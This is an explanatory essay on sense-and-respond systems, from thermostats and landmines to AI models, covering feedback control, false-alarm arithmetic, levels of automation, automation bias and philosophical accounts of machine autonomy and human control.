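# Sense-and-respond systems: autonomy, human control and accountability when machines act on sensed conditions

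## What a sense-and-respond system is

A sense-and-respond system measures a condition and acts when the measurement meets a preset test, without a person deciding in that instance. Household thermostats work this way, as do landmines, ships' anti-missile guns, software that keeps airliners from stalling, share-trading programs, and implants that monitor a patient's heart rhythm and deliver a shock. Some of these designs are centuries old, and some now run on AI. In all of them, a person sets the rule beforehand and the machine later applies it to circumstances that person has not seen.

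Engineers, lawyers and philosophers argue about such systems because, if nobody chose a particular shot, trade or shock, it is not obvious who controlled it or who should answer for it.

### The parts, in a thermostat and a landmine

A sense-and-respond system needs a sensor, a test on the sensed data (the trigger condition), a response, and a link that carries the result of the test to whatever performs the response. The computer scientist K. Mani Chandy (2016), in *Event Driven Architecture*, gives a longer list: sensors and other data sources, processors that combine readings and detect patterns, responders, communication links, and administrative software for monitoring and adjusting the whole. His student Agostino Capponi (2006), in *Estimation Problems in Sense and Respond Systems*, reduced such a system to a set of "when-then" rules that prescribe a response when a condition holds.

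The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* illustrates one such rule with a home thermostat on a cold night. It is 50°F outside, and the thermostat keeps the house at 55°F until 6 a.m., when its setting rises to 65°F. The sensor now reads about ten degrees below the setting. The controller, which does little more than compare these two temperatures, sends a signal that opens the gas valve. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it through the walls and roof, so the room warms. When the temperature is slightly above 65°F, the valve closes and the well-insulated house cools slowly. When it is slightly below 65°F, the valve opens again. The margin on either side keeps the furnace from switching on and off rapidly. The cycle repeats until somebody changes the setting.

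None of this takes intelligence. A strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms can both sense and test. But the system acts on a reading, which may differ from the condition that people care about. If a thermostat set to 68°F is in a living room with a roaring fire, someone in the study can still be cold. The same chapter repeats a story about a new employee at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain reading below 300°. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. Automatic systems fail in the same way when they satisfy the test without correcting the condition.

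A landmine has the same parts. In the Chinese Type 72 non-metallic anti-tank mine, the sensor is a flexible plastic plate, and the test is the plate's stiffness, because it takes a load of about 300 kg to push it down far enough. After roughly 9 mm of travel, the plate presses on the fuze, which is the link, and the fuze releases a cocked striker that sets off 5.4 kg of explosive. A soldier lays the mine, arms it and leaves. The cycle runs once, when a vehicle drives over the mine, perhaps years later. The mine needs no electricity or computer. A person on foot is too light to set it off, but a loaded farm truck can set it off just as a tank can.

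The furnace changes the temperature that the sensor measures, so the next reading can correct a wrong response. Control engineers call this feedback. A mine has no feedback and responds only once, so it cannot correct a mistake.

People who write about newer weapons describe them in nearly the same terms. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explainer by Neil Davison, describes sensors and software that match what they detect against a "target profile", such as the shape of a military vehicle or the movement of a person. The profile is the weapon's trigger condition, so the vehicle or victim triggers the strike, not the user. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper from the campaign group Article 36, proposes basing the definition of these weapons on the profile, because their physical structures vary while the process stays the same.

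### Where the term comes from

Sense-and-respond machines are much older than the term. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* traces the float valve in a toilet tank back to antiquity, when it kept wine vessels full. In about 1620 Cornelis Drebbel designed an egg incubator in which warming alcohol raised a rod and lowered the damper on the fire. Around 1788 James Watt's workshop fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that dropped as the engine slowed, opening the steam valve. The astronomer G. B. Airy used a governor to turn his telescopes to compensate for the earth's rotation, and found that the governor could become "perfectly wild". He was the first to analyse this instability with differential equations, and James Clerk Maxwell studied it systematically in 1868.

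The step from telling a person something to acting on it can be small. modbs' *Electric thermostat*, a short history from the building trade press, credits the invention to Warren S. Johnson, who taught at a college in Whitewater, Wisconsin, from 1876. His early thermostats rang a bell in the furnace room and showed "warm" or "cold", so that the janitor could move the dampers. Johnson's 1886 patent, *Temperature Regulator*, describes a thermostat that operated the heating valve and the furnace drafts itself. Only this later thermostat is a sense-and-respond system in the strict sense. The earlier ones provided decision support, which informs or recommends but leaves the choice of action to a person.

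Refineries and other process plants ran on loops like Johnson's later one, and engineers there came to speak of sensing and responding. The textbook chapter works out the benefit of feedback for a car's cruise control. If the controller ignores the speedometer, a slope of 1% costs the car 5 mph. If it feeds the measured speed back, the result in the chapter's simplified model is

y = (100/101)r − (5/101)w

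where y is the actual speed, r the chosen speed and w the slope in percent. The same slope now costs about 0.05 mph. The car also runs about 1% slow on level road, which the designer can cure by adjusting the setting.

Stephan Haeckel, a strategist at IBM, brought the phrase into management in the early 1990s. *Managing by Wire* (Haeckel and Nolan, 1993) contrasted industrial giants that make and sell with companies that sense and respond to changing customer needs. *Expert Voice* (Haeckel, 2001) later compared the two to a bus company that schedules its stops and a taxi company that dispatches cars. Haeckel's scheme and the IBM software that followed it were mostly closer to Johnson's bell than to his valve, because people did much of the responding. According to *Origins and Directions in Sense & Respond Research* (Buckley, 2005), Haeckel expected the people in an organisation to sense,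 interpret, decide and act themselves, and specified no technology for it. The IBM software compared business measures with thresholds, raised an alert when a measure crossed one, and proposed actions to managers.

Chandy's group at the California Institute of Technology used the same term in the 2000s for systems that could act on what they sensed. Capponi credits the term to Haeckel and his co-author, but his own example is a security system that responds to the detection of an intruder with "fast engagement of the threat". He notes that if the system takes too long to reach a result, the intruder may already have done the damage. John Parkinson, in *Strong Signals*, a column for IT managers, concluded that systems that must act as fast as the changes they sense generally cannot have humans in the loop. In *Community Sense and Respond*, Krause, Chandy and colleagues later proposed pooling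 readings from sensors held by ordinary people to detect an earthquake and stop trains and elevators.

### Events, and what mistakes cost

*Towards a Theory of Events* (Chandy, Charpentier and Capponi, 2007) defines an event as "a state change that is significant to some agent". A change is significant if the agent should act on it, even if only by registering the information. Because the passage of time counts as a change of state, an absence of change can also be an event, as when a sensor that should report every minute stops reporting. Identifying an event therefore requires a judgement about importance, so whoever supplies the data and whoever acts on it need what Chandy and colleagues call a shared model of which changes matter.

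Chandy and colleagues sort applications into three types. Monitoring means watching an environment for something that calls for action. Continuous control means adjusting constantly, as an autopilot does while a plane cruises. A mode change replaces one control law with another, as when the plane enters a different phase of flight. Continuous control, which is what a thermostat does, already had a theory, and they left it out of theirs. They were interested in systems that do nothing nearly all the time and must then act correctly.

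Such a system can go wrong by responding when the condition is absent (a false alarm) or by not responding when it is present (a miss). *Smart Systems Sense and Respond* (2009), a post on Chandy's blog, illustrates both errors with a zebra, which dies of exhaustion if it keeps running from harmless things and also dies if it fails to run from a real threat. Chandy and colleagues set out these two errors and the two correct outcomes, with a rough cost for each.

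| Outcome | How often | Cost or benefit each time |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Occasional | High cost |
| Miss | Very rare | Enormous cost |
| Correct response | Rare | Enormous benefit |
| Correct inaction | All the time | Low benefit |

These entries suit a tsunami warning, which is one of their examples. Overestimating the wave makes the authorities clear a beach unnecessarily, while underestimating it leaves people on the sand. A program that trades shares would need different entries, as would a thermostat, for which neither error matters much. Chandy and colleagues treat design as minimising expected cost over the system's lifetime, within limits on what it costs to build and maintain. They value a piece of information by the difference between the cost of the response with it and the cost without it. If an alert requires both X and Y, a fresh reading of Y has no value while X is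 false, so the sensor can save its battery.

Capponi also counts two delays against a system, one between the start of the condition and its detection, and one between detection and response. A system that waits for more readings raises fewer false alarms but responds later. Statisticians formalise this trade-off as minimising the expected number of readings between the change and the alarm, while requiring an average of at least c readings before a false alarm when no change occurs.

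### How often an alarm is right

When a condition is rare, even an accurate sensor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system makes a million checks and the condition is present in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 in total. If the sensor detects 99% of those, it gives 99 true alarms and misses one. If it also gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other 999,900 checks, that adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of the roughly 1,099 alarms are then correct.

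When the sensor raises an alarm, the chance that the condition is present is about 9%. A buyer who read "99% detection, 0.1% false alarms" on the data sheet would probably have guessed far higher. The sensor is a good one, since its alarm raises that chance from 0.01%, a factor of about 900. But checks where the condition is absent outnumber the others by 9,999 to 1, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for every true one.

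Whether the system should act on a 9% chance depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the alarm is right, C the cost of a needless response, and L the harm that a needed response averts, less whatever that response itself costs. Acting on the alarm gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it pays when

pL > (1 − p)C

and rearranging gives the rule: respond when p > C/(C + L). With p at 9%, L must be a little over 10 times C. If a needless emergency stop of a train costs £1,000, automatic braking on this alarm makes sense only where a needed stop averts more than about £10,000 of harm. For a train heading towards a broken bridge that is an easy condition to meet.

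The same arithmetic helps to choose the sensor's setting. Suppose a stricter setting catches 90 of the 100 cases and gives only 100 false alarms. Its alarms are right 47% of the time, but the sensitive setting catches nine more cases and gives 900 more false alarms. The sensitive setting is therefore the better choice only if L is more than about 100 times C. If the owner moves the system, unaltered, to a place where the condition is ten times rarer, p at the sensitive setting drops to about 1%, and responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if L is more than roughly 100 times C.

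The rule requires an estimate of p, which is hardest to make for the rare events that matter most. It also assumes that C and L fall on the same party, but often the system's owner avoids L while somebody else bears C. For example, an army that lays a mine does not pay for a farm truck that the mine destroys.

### Where people still choose

People make choices at four points around the loop, though none of them decides individual cases. The first is when they write the rule. *Managing By Wire, Revisited* (Ing and Simmonds, 2000) quotes Haeckel and Nolan's view that corporate managers, not IT professionals, should decide which market signals to sense, how to interpret them and how to respond. *Smart Systems are based on Models* (2009), another post from Chandy's blog, argues more generally that the choice of sensors, the analysis of their data and the kind of response all rest on some model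 of the environment, often an unstated one. Writing the rule also involves C and L, even if nobody writes them down.

Choosing where to install the system is separate from choosing its rule, and a sound rule can fail in the wrong place. One of the textbook's authors had his kitchen renovated, and the new ovens were put against a wall with the thermostat on the other side. When dinner is baking on a cold day, the ovens warm the thermostat, so the heating stays off and he freezes in his study, even though the thermostat is working perfectly. An anti-tank mine on a road that farmers use is a much graver case of the same problem, because the mine's location determines what will press on its plate.

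Then somebody switches the system on. For many systems, this is the last time a person can compare the rule with the surroundings. According to Davison, the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know specifically who or what it will strike, or precisely where or when. A householder who turns on the heating also does not know exactly when the furnace will light, but can turn it off again.

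When people review a system's performance afterwards, they usually have better evidence of false alarms than of misses. False alarms tend to generate complaints, while a miss may leave no trace in the system's own records. An automatic response can also destroy the evidence of whether it was needed, because once a train has stopped, nobody can observe what would have happened further down the line. Regular checks help a little, since Chandy and colleagues observe that a component that fails to report on schedule has probably stopped working. According to the 2009 post on models, users should keep checking whether the system's assumptions still hold. Few thermostat owners do this, and an army cannot do it for mines in an area it has left.

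### Fixed rules, learned detectors and general AI models

In his 2016 essay *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, security specialist Bruce Schneier divides networked devices into sensors, actuators and "the stuff in the middle". AI can be used in any of the three, but it makes the most difference in the middle.

With a fixed rule, a person writes the test and other people can read it, even if the rule is a bad one. An engineer can check it by loading the mine's plate with 290 kg and then with 310 kg and seeing whether each weight triggers the mine.

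A learned detector replaces the written test with a statistical model. Developers collect labelled examples, such as images with and without a vehicle, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The output is usually a score, and a person still sets the score above which the system responds. The threshold rule therefore applies as before, with detection and false-alarm rates that the developers measure on test data. Those rates are reliable only to the extent that the test data resemble the conditions in which the system is used. The developers also cannot work out from the model which inputs will trigger a response, as they could from a written rule. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military domain* warns that opponents may tamper with data or exploit weaknesses in the model.

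A system can use learning in only part of its loop. Some thermostats use a motion detector to learn when people are at home and choose the temperature setting accordingly, but still compare the temperature with that setting and control the gas valve in the usual way. *Smart Systems in Business* (2009), also from Chandy's blog, describes systems that go further, adapting what they monitor and how much weight they give each source of data. The rules in such a system may have changed since someone last reviewed them.

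A general AI model, such as a large language model, can take over still more of the step between sensing and responding. It takes instructions in ordinary language, interprets many kinds of readings, and can choose both the response and when to make it. Decision-making by distributed software agents is no longer the "computationally intractable" problem, bordering on artificial intelligence, that Buckley described in a 2005 survey of the field. The difficulty now is predicting what the system will do. An operator might tell a general model to watch a building and deal with anything that looks wrong. There is then no single p to estimate and no single C, because calling a guard, locking a door and cutting the power are different responses with different costs, and the model may choose differently on two similar nights.

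The operator can restore some of that predictability by limiting the model to a short list of permitted actions, or by letting it interpret the camera images while a fixed rule controls the locks. The fixed part is then the only part whose behaviour anyone can work out before switching the system on.

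## How automatic response differs from decision support

Warren Johnson's first thermostat rang a bell for the janitor, and his later one opened the valve itself. Many modern systems fall between the two. A hospital program might propose a dose and wait for a nurse to confirm it, or start the dose in thirty seconds unless the nurse cancels. Engineers describe such designs with two standard scales, one of ten levels and one of four stages. Both measure how much of the work the machine does, so they only partly show whether a person made the choice.

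### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the ten levels for remotely operated underwater robots in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked alone on the seabed. Sheridan and Verplank wanted arrangements in between, where an operator gives the machine a short job and watches. Their laboratory at MIT was developing a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt in this way. The arm turned the nut and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could stop the arm by pressing a button or pulling on the control stick.

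Writers on weapons and AI more often use three cruder terms. A person is in the loop if each action needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person can only watch and stop the system, and out of the loop if the person can do neither once it is running. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reprints a condensed version of the ten levels, which these terms match fairly well.

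| Level | What the computer does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does the whole task |
| 2 | Offers all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop for that action |
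| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the person | Out of the loop |

At level 7, whether the human is on the loop or out of it depends on what counts as one action. If a ship's gun reports each round after firing it, the gunner is out of the loop for that round, but he is on the loop for the burst if he can stop it partway.

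The condensed list leaves out parts of the 1978 report. The original table ran to three pages, and its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". In the original level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The short version changed this to "a restricted time to veto", which may be too short to use. Johnson and colleagues also note that the original level 6 lists no stop function, although it needs one. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected.

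A higher level also does not always mean more machine control. At level 3, the computer only shortens a list of options, but if it drops one that the person has no other way of learning about, it has already determined much of the choice. Johnson and colleagues add that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. A home thermostat is at level 10 for opening the gas valve and at level 1 for choosing how warm the house should be.

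### Four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Suppose a patient in intensive care has a sensor that reads her blood sugar every few minutes. A system that only collects information alerts the nurse to a high reading. One that also analyses the information compares the reading with the patient's feeding record and recent insulin, and predicts that her sugar will stay too high for several hours. If the system also selects an action, it recommends a specific increase in her insulin. If it also carries out the action, an infusion pump changes the rate without anyone having to touch it.

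Hospitals can also choose which stages to automate. Software can make the diagnosis on its own and leave a doctor to choose the treatment unaided, or a doctor can make the diagnosis and enter it into software that calculates the dose and starts the pump. Both might rate as "medium automation" on a single scale, even though the software chooses the treatment only in the second case.

A landmine and a thermostat both automate all four stages, with hardly any analysis. Decision support stops earlier, but it can automate much of the selecting stage, because a program that recommends a single dose has largely selected it.

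### Vetoes, unread approvals and fixed procedures

The insulin program might display its proposed dose and start the pump ten seconds later unless the nurse cancels. A nurse who is at the bedside, is looking at the screen and knows the patient can stop a bad dose, but one who needs five seconds to reach the screen and another twenty to read the chart will run out of time. The software is at level 6 in both cases, but the second nurse would need a longer window, such as a minute, to use her right to object.

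A veto window does not necessarily make people passive. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an earlier experiment that compared an aid that only recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected within a fixed window. People using the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it later broke down completely. The time limit may have pushed them to check. However, the result is hard to interpret because the groups worked under different time pressure and practice had a strong effect.

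A nurse who has all the time she needs but presses "confirm" every time without reading is formally in the loop, at level 5. Unlike the nurse who could not reach the screen, she could have refused any of the doses. But she does not select any of them, and the system would deliver the same doses slightly sooner if it did not wait for her to confirm.

People show some tendency to lean on a machine's answer, which psychologists call automation bias. Manzey and colleagues review two earlier studies in which participants monitored a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it against the other readings, and participants who had never seen the aid fail checked least. Only a minority of those who checked everything made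 the mistake. In Manzey and colleagues' own second experiment, some people still followed the aid after checking, because they discounted a reading that contradicted it or looked at the reading without taking it in. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the right screen is weak evidence that the reviewer judged the case.

The third awkward design is an alarm with only one permitted response. Suppose the hospital orders nurses to give a set dose whenever the alarm sounds. The nurse gives the dose, but whoever wrote the order chose it, perhaps a year ago. She may still notice that the sensor has come off the patient's arm, and if the order lets her withhold the dose for that reason, she keeps a small but valuable choice. If the hospital disciplines every nurse who departs from the order, the design is very close to an automatic response, even though a person carries it out.

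In decision support, unlike automatic response, a person selects each action and could have chosen differently in time. To have that choice in practice, the person needs the relevant information, enough time to use it, and the authority to refuse. A confirm button does not guarantee any of these, so the same software can be decision support on a quiet hospital ward and an automatic response on a crowded one, where staff may lack time to assess its output. Courts have faced the same difficulty, including the EU's highest court in the SCHUFA case on credit scores.

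### When a reviewer improves the result

A human reviewer may not be worth adding, even one who makes real choices. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a simple criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. The designer calculates the expected value of each, given its rates of misses and false alarms, and chooses the option with the higher value. The same method can be used to decide whether to add a reviewer to an alarm, with one extra term for delay.

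Take the earlier alarm, which is right 9% of the time (p = 0.09), and let a needless response cost C = 1 and a timely, needed one gain L = 20. Responding automatically to every alarm is worth, on average,

pL − (1 − p)C = 1.80 − 0.91 = 0.89

per alarm. Now add a reviewer who approves 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, and assume that the review itself costs nothing. Let d be the chance that the harm arrives before the reviewer acts. The average value becomes

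0.95 × p(1 − d)L − 0.10 × (1 − p)C = 1.71(1 − d) − 0.09

With no delay, responding after review has a value of about 1.62, nearly twice that of responding automatically, because the reviewer rejects nine in ten false alarms and only one in twenty true ones. As d rises, more of the approved responses come too late, and once d passes about 0.43, automatic response does better.

The break-even point moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

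| Assumption changed | Break-even d |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| Each review costs 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Reviewer approves half of the false alarms | 0.21 |
| L is 100 | 0.04 |
| Sensor at the stricter setting, so p is 0.47 | 0 |

Delay matters more when the harm is greater, so review is hardest to justify on grounds of expected loss in some of the cases where people most want it. With the stricter sensor, nearly half of the alarms are right, and the loss from wrongly rejecting true alarms equals the loss avoided by rejecting false ones. Even an instant review then gains nothing, so a better detector can make the same reviewer useless. The nurse who approves everything unread also has a break-even point of zero, because she only adds delay.

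This is the usual argument for removing the human, and it depends on volume as well as speed. The sensor in the earlier example raised about 1,100 alarms in a million checks. If it makes that many checks every day and each alarm takes three minutes to review, the owner needs seven people working full shifts to cover 55 hours of review a day. With only one reviewer, most alarms wait in a queue, and d rises towards 1 even if the harm develops slowly. Cyber defence has to deal with both volume and speed. Software can cut an infected computer off from the network almost at once, while an intruder may have moved to other machines before an analyst reaches the alert.

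The result changes if the system's owner does not bear C, as when a bank's fraud filter blocks an honest customer's card. Automatic response is then worth 1.80 to the bank and review at most 1.71, so the bank gains by removing the reviewer even if review causes no delay. Its customers lose a reviewer who would have rejected nine in ten of the mistaken blocks.

The calculation also treats the reviewer's 95% and 10% as fixed, but they probably vary, because working alongside a machine changes how well people judge.

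### What automation does to the people who work with it

The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, giving equal ranks where differences were not statistically significant. They then correlated the two rankings and averaged the results across the experiments. A value of +1 would mean that every step up in automation went with a better score, and −1 with a worse one.

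| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
| Taking over after a failure | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −.242 |

More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked and worse performance when people had to take over after it failed. Situation awareness, which means knowing what the system is doing and its current state, also declined. Workload fell too, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* explains that people who take over from failed automation can be slower or less accurate than if they had never had its help.

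The harm was more pronounced in six of the experiments, where the conditions ranged from machines that only analysed information to machines that helped to select the action. Across these six, the correlation with routine performance rose to .68, while the correlation with taking over after a failure dropped to −.90. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and that they lose this awareness when a machine chooses for them. If they are right, decision support that recommends actions can also cause this harm. A hospital where software recommends every dose may see much of the harm of automation, even though nurses control the pump and make each final choice.

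Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots had to deal with ice forming on the wing or the tail, which call for different responses. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots made better decisions with either aid when it was right, but did worse than with no aid when it was wrong. They often followed the wrong advice although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Errors by the aid that recommended a response worsened their decisions more.

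The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments measured taking over after a failure, and the same three Berlin researchers ran both, with students as participants. In one of them, the 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students managed faults in the air supply of a simulated space capsule. One group worked by hand. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, an aid that also listed the repairs, or an aid that also carried out the repairs once the student approved. Only students with the last kind of aid had trouble taking over. In this experiment, then, the trouble began when the aid went from selecting an action to carrying it out, a stage later than in the meta-analysis.

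*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a similar result from an experiment with thirty people. Automating the execution of actions helped most during normal operation but hurt recovery after a failure. Automating the choice between options was associated with higher situation awareness.

In the Berlin experiment, automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that only diagnosed, even though people could check most diagnoses by opening just two to four readings. An aid that diagnoses without recommending an action may protect a person's ability to take over but do little to make that person question the machine.

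### Whether this holds in real workplaces

Most of these experiments tested students on a task they had learned for the experiment. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 used participants who weren't students, and that one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the lumberjack effect in these four. They work on control rooms for nuclear plants and other complex processes, and they doubt that a designer of such rooms can predict much from a level of automation.

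Some engineers who tried the levels of automation have given them up. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, several airlines wrote fixed levels into their rules for pilots but later withdrew them, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions on and off in combinations that don't fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

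In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning ran their own test, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator with varying amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected changes in workload and in handling failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the software guiding the operators kept working. Such software might well help people handle a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of what they would do if the software itself gave a wrong instruction. The study also did not measure routine performance, and the operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend of feeling out of the loop. The objection about the valve seems decisive for the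 narrow claim, since testing a model of what happens when automation fails requires automation that fails. Evidence from professionals is still missing, though, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex workplaces.

One result from a more realistic task supports leaving the final step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. The study concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release for performance reasons, apart from any moral argument.

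In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people looked for aircraft on conflicting courses in simulated air traffic control, using a highly automated system and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The highlighting could help people catch a failure of the main system as long as the highlighting stayed reliable. When both failed, people were worse at noticing the main system's failure because they had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. The same presumably applies to someone reviewing an alarm, who can do little about a bad reading if the review screen takes its data from the same sensor as the alarm.

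*Transparent systems, opaque results*, which tested an aid for avoiding collisions at sea, notes that most earlier research on what makes people depend on such aids studied ones that diagnose. Diagnosis is a milder form of support than recommending an action, which is the kind now in dispute. The paper lists four influences on dependence: the degree of automation, the aid's reliability, the difficulty of the problem, and how well people can see what the aid is doing and why. A recommendation from an opaque but usually correct system could therefore be harder to resist than its degree of automation alone would suggest.

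The effect of time pressure on people's judgment is also unsettled, though it matters for every veto window. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice to pathologists, describes earlier findings as conflicting and suggests that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may vary with the task. It also cites evidence that less experienced doctors more readily change a diagnosis when a system disagrees with them. If the same is true of nurses at the bedside, a ten-second window that works for a senior nurse may leave a new nurse with no real choice, and a designer would have to test the window with both.

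## Whether such a system makes autonomous decisions

When the nurse has too little time to veto a dose, people naturally say that the software decided it. Engineers would call such software autonomous, but philosophers use that word for people who run their own lives. Someone who confuses the two meanings can infer from the lack of an operator that a machine made up its own mind.

### Two meanings of autonomy

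Operational autonomy is the ability to act for some time without an operator's input. Personal autonomy means governing one's own conduct by reasons or values one accepts. Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman draw nearly the same distinction in a chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). Johnson's refrigerator is operationally autonomous because it keeps its temperature without her doing anything. It still depends on her to pay the electricity bill and on the power company's staff to come to work.

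According to Johnson and Noorman, people who call a machine an agent may mean only that it affects what happens, as a landmine does. They may mean that it does a job on someone's behalf, as a traffic light does for the police officer who used to stand at the crossroads. Or they may mean that it is autonomous, which can mean either that it operates independently, as a refrigerator does, or that it can choose freely and act for reasons, as humans can. Johnson and Noorman think moral rules apply only to beings with this human capacity, because it makes no sense to tell something what it ought to do if it cannot choose.

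Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, accepts that machines make a difference and do jobs for people, but would stop calling them autonomous in either sense. He objects to the operational sense because developers prepare a system, run it, repair it when an error occurs and run it again. He argues that its abilities come from this whole cycle, so no clear line separates the independent machine from the people who built it. The cycle shows that people deserve much of the credit for what the system can do, but not that it needs them while it is running. A thermostat that an electrician had to fix twice still turns on the heating while everyone is asleep. Tollon allows that "autonomous" may fit a description of the finished system.

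Tollon's objection to the human sense of autonomy is stronger. Johnson and Noorman place intentional human behaviour "outside the ordinary realm of material causality", which takes one side in the dispute over free will. On their view, nobody could say what sets people apart from machines until philosophers had settled whether people are free in this way. Many philosophers doubt that freedom requires exemption from material causality. In a survey cited in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), almost 60% of professional philosophers held that free will is compatible with determinism. Tollon recommends accounts of autonomy that avoid the dispute, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act in accordance with one's aims, but leaves others to develop one.

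### Three systems and six accounts

Three examples show how much the answer depends on the account of autonomy used. They are a home thermostat that raises its own setting at 6 a.m., a driverless car with nobody at the wheel, and a general AI model that a warehouse owner has told to deal with burglar alarm alerts. If a side door opens at 2 a.m. and an alert arrives, the model can look at the cameras, read the staff calendar, phone the guard, lock the doors or do nothing.

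The simplest account treats a system as autonomous if it acts without an operator. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) quotes a current definition of this kind, in which an AI agent is autonomous if it can function with little or no human intervention after deployment. All three systems meet this definition, as does a landmine. The definition helps an owner work out how many staff to hire, but it cannot show that one of these systems decides anything the others do not.

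*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) sets a stricter test. It calls a system interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. The thermostat is interactive because it opens the gas valve in response to cold. It is also autonomous because its clock raises the setting at 6 a.m. even if nothing in the room has changed. It is adaptable only if it learns when people are at home.

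Even this verdict depends on what Floridi and Sanders call a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of features to observe. Floridi's chapter in Kroes and Verbeek illustrates the idea with a conversation about what is probably a car. A collector mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner, a hobby mechanic mentions the replacement engine, and an economist mentions the price of spare parts. Similarly, someone who watches a learning thermostat operate sees its rule change from month to month, while an engineer who reads its program sees a fixed learning procedure updating stored numbers.

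The driverless car is interactive and autonomous. If its maker freezes the software between updates, a single car is not adaptable, although the fleet changes over a year. The warehouse model may also be frozen, but it can write itself a note that the side door blows open in high winds and treat the next alert differently, so judged by its behaviour, it has changed its rule. Floridi and Sanders conclude that such systems can be moral agents without minds, free will or responsibility. They count an agent as good if all its actions respect a set threshold and as evil if any action violates it. They deliberately leave aside whether anything inside the system resembles deciding.

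For engineers, Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, defines autonomy as achieving a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. He divides it into five functions:

- perception, which interprets unclear sensor data;
- reflection, which builds and updates a model of the surroundings;
- goal management, which chooses the goals to pursue at the moment;
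- planning, which works out how to reach them;
- self-adaptation, which adjusts goals and plans through learning and reasoning.

A system needs at least one of these to count as autonomous, and it becomes more autonomous as it takes over more of them from people. The thermostat has none. Its readings need no interpretation, its goals are fixed, and it only switches on or off at two temperatures, so Sifakis calls it automated but not autonomous. A chess-playing robot can see the whole board, so it faces difficulty only in its goals and plans. A driverless car needs all five, because vehicles come and go, traffic rules are hard to formalise, and its goals can conflict with other cars' goals. The warehouse model also performs all five in some form. It interprets a blurred image, works out who is probably in the building, balances protecting the stock against locking someone in, plans its calls,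 and changes the plan if the guard does not answer.

Sifakis's list distinguishes the car from the thermostat, which the simplest account could not do. But by "reflection" he means keeping an accurate model of the road, which a car can do perfectly without considering whether its journey is worth making.

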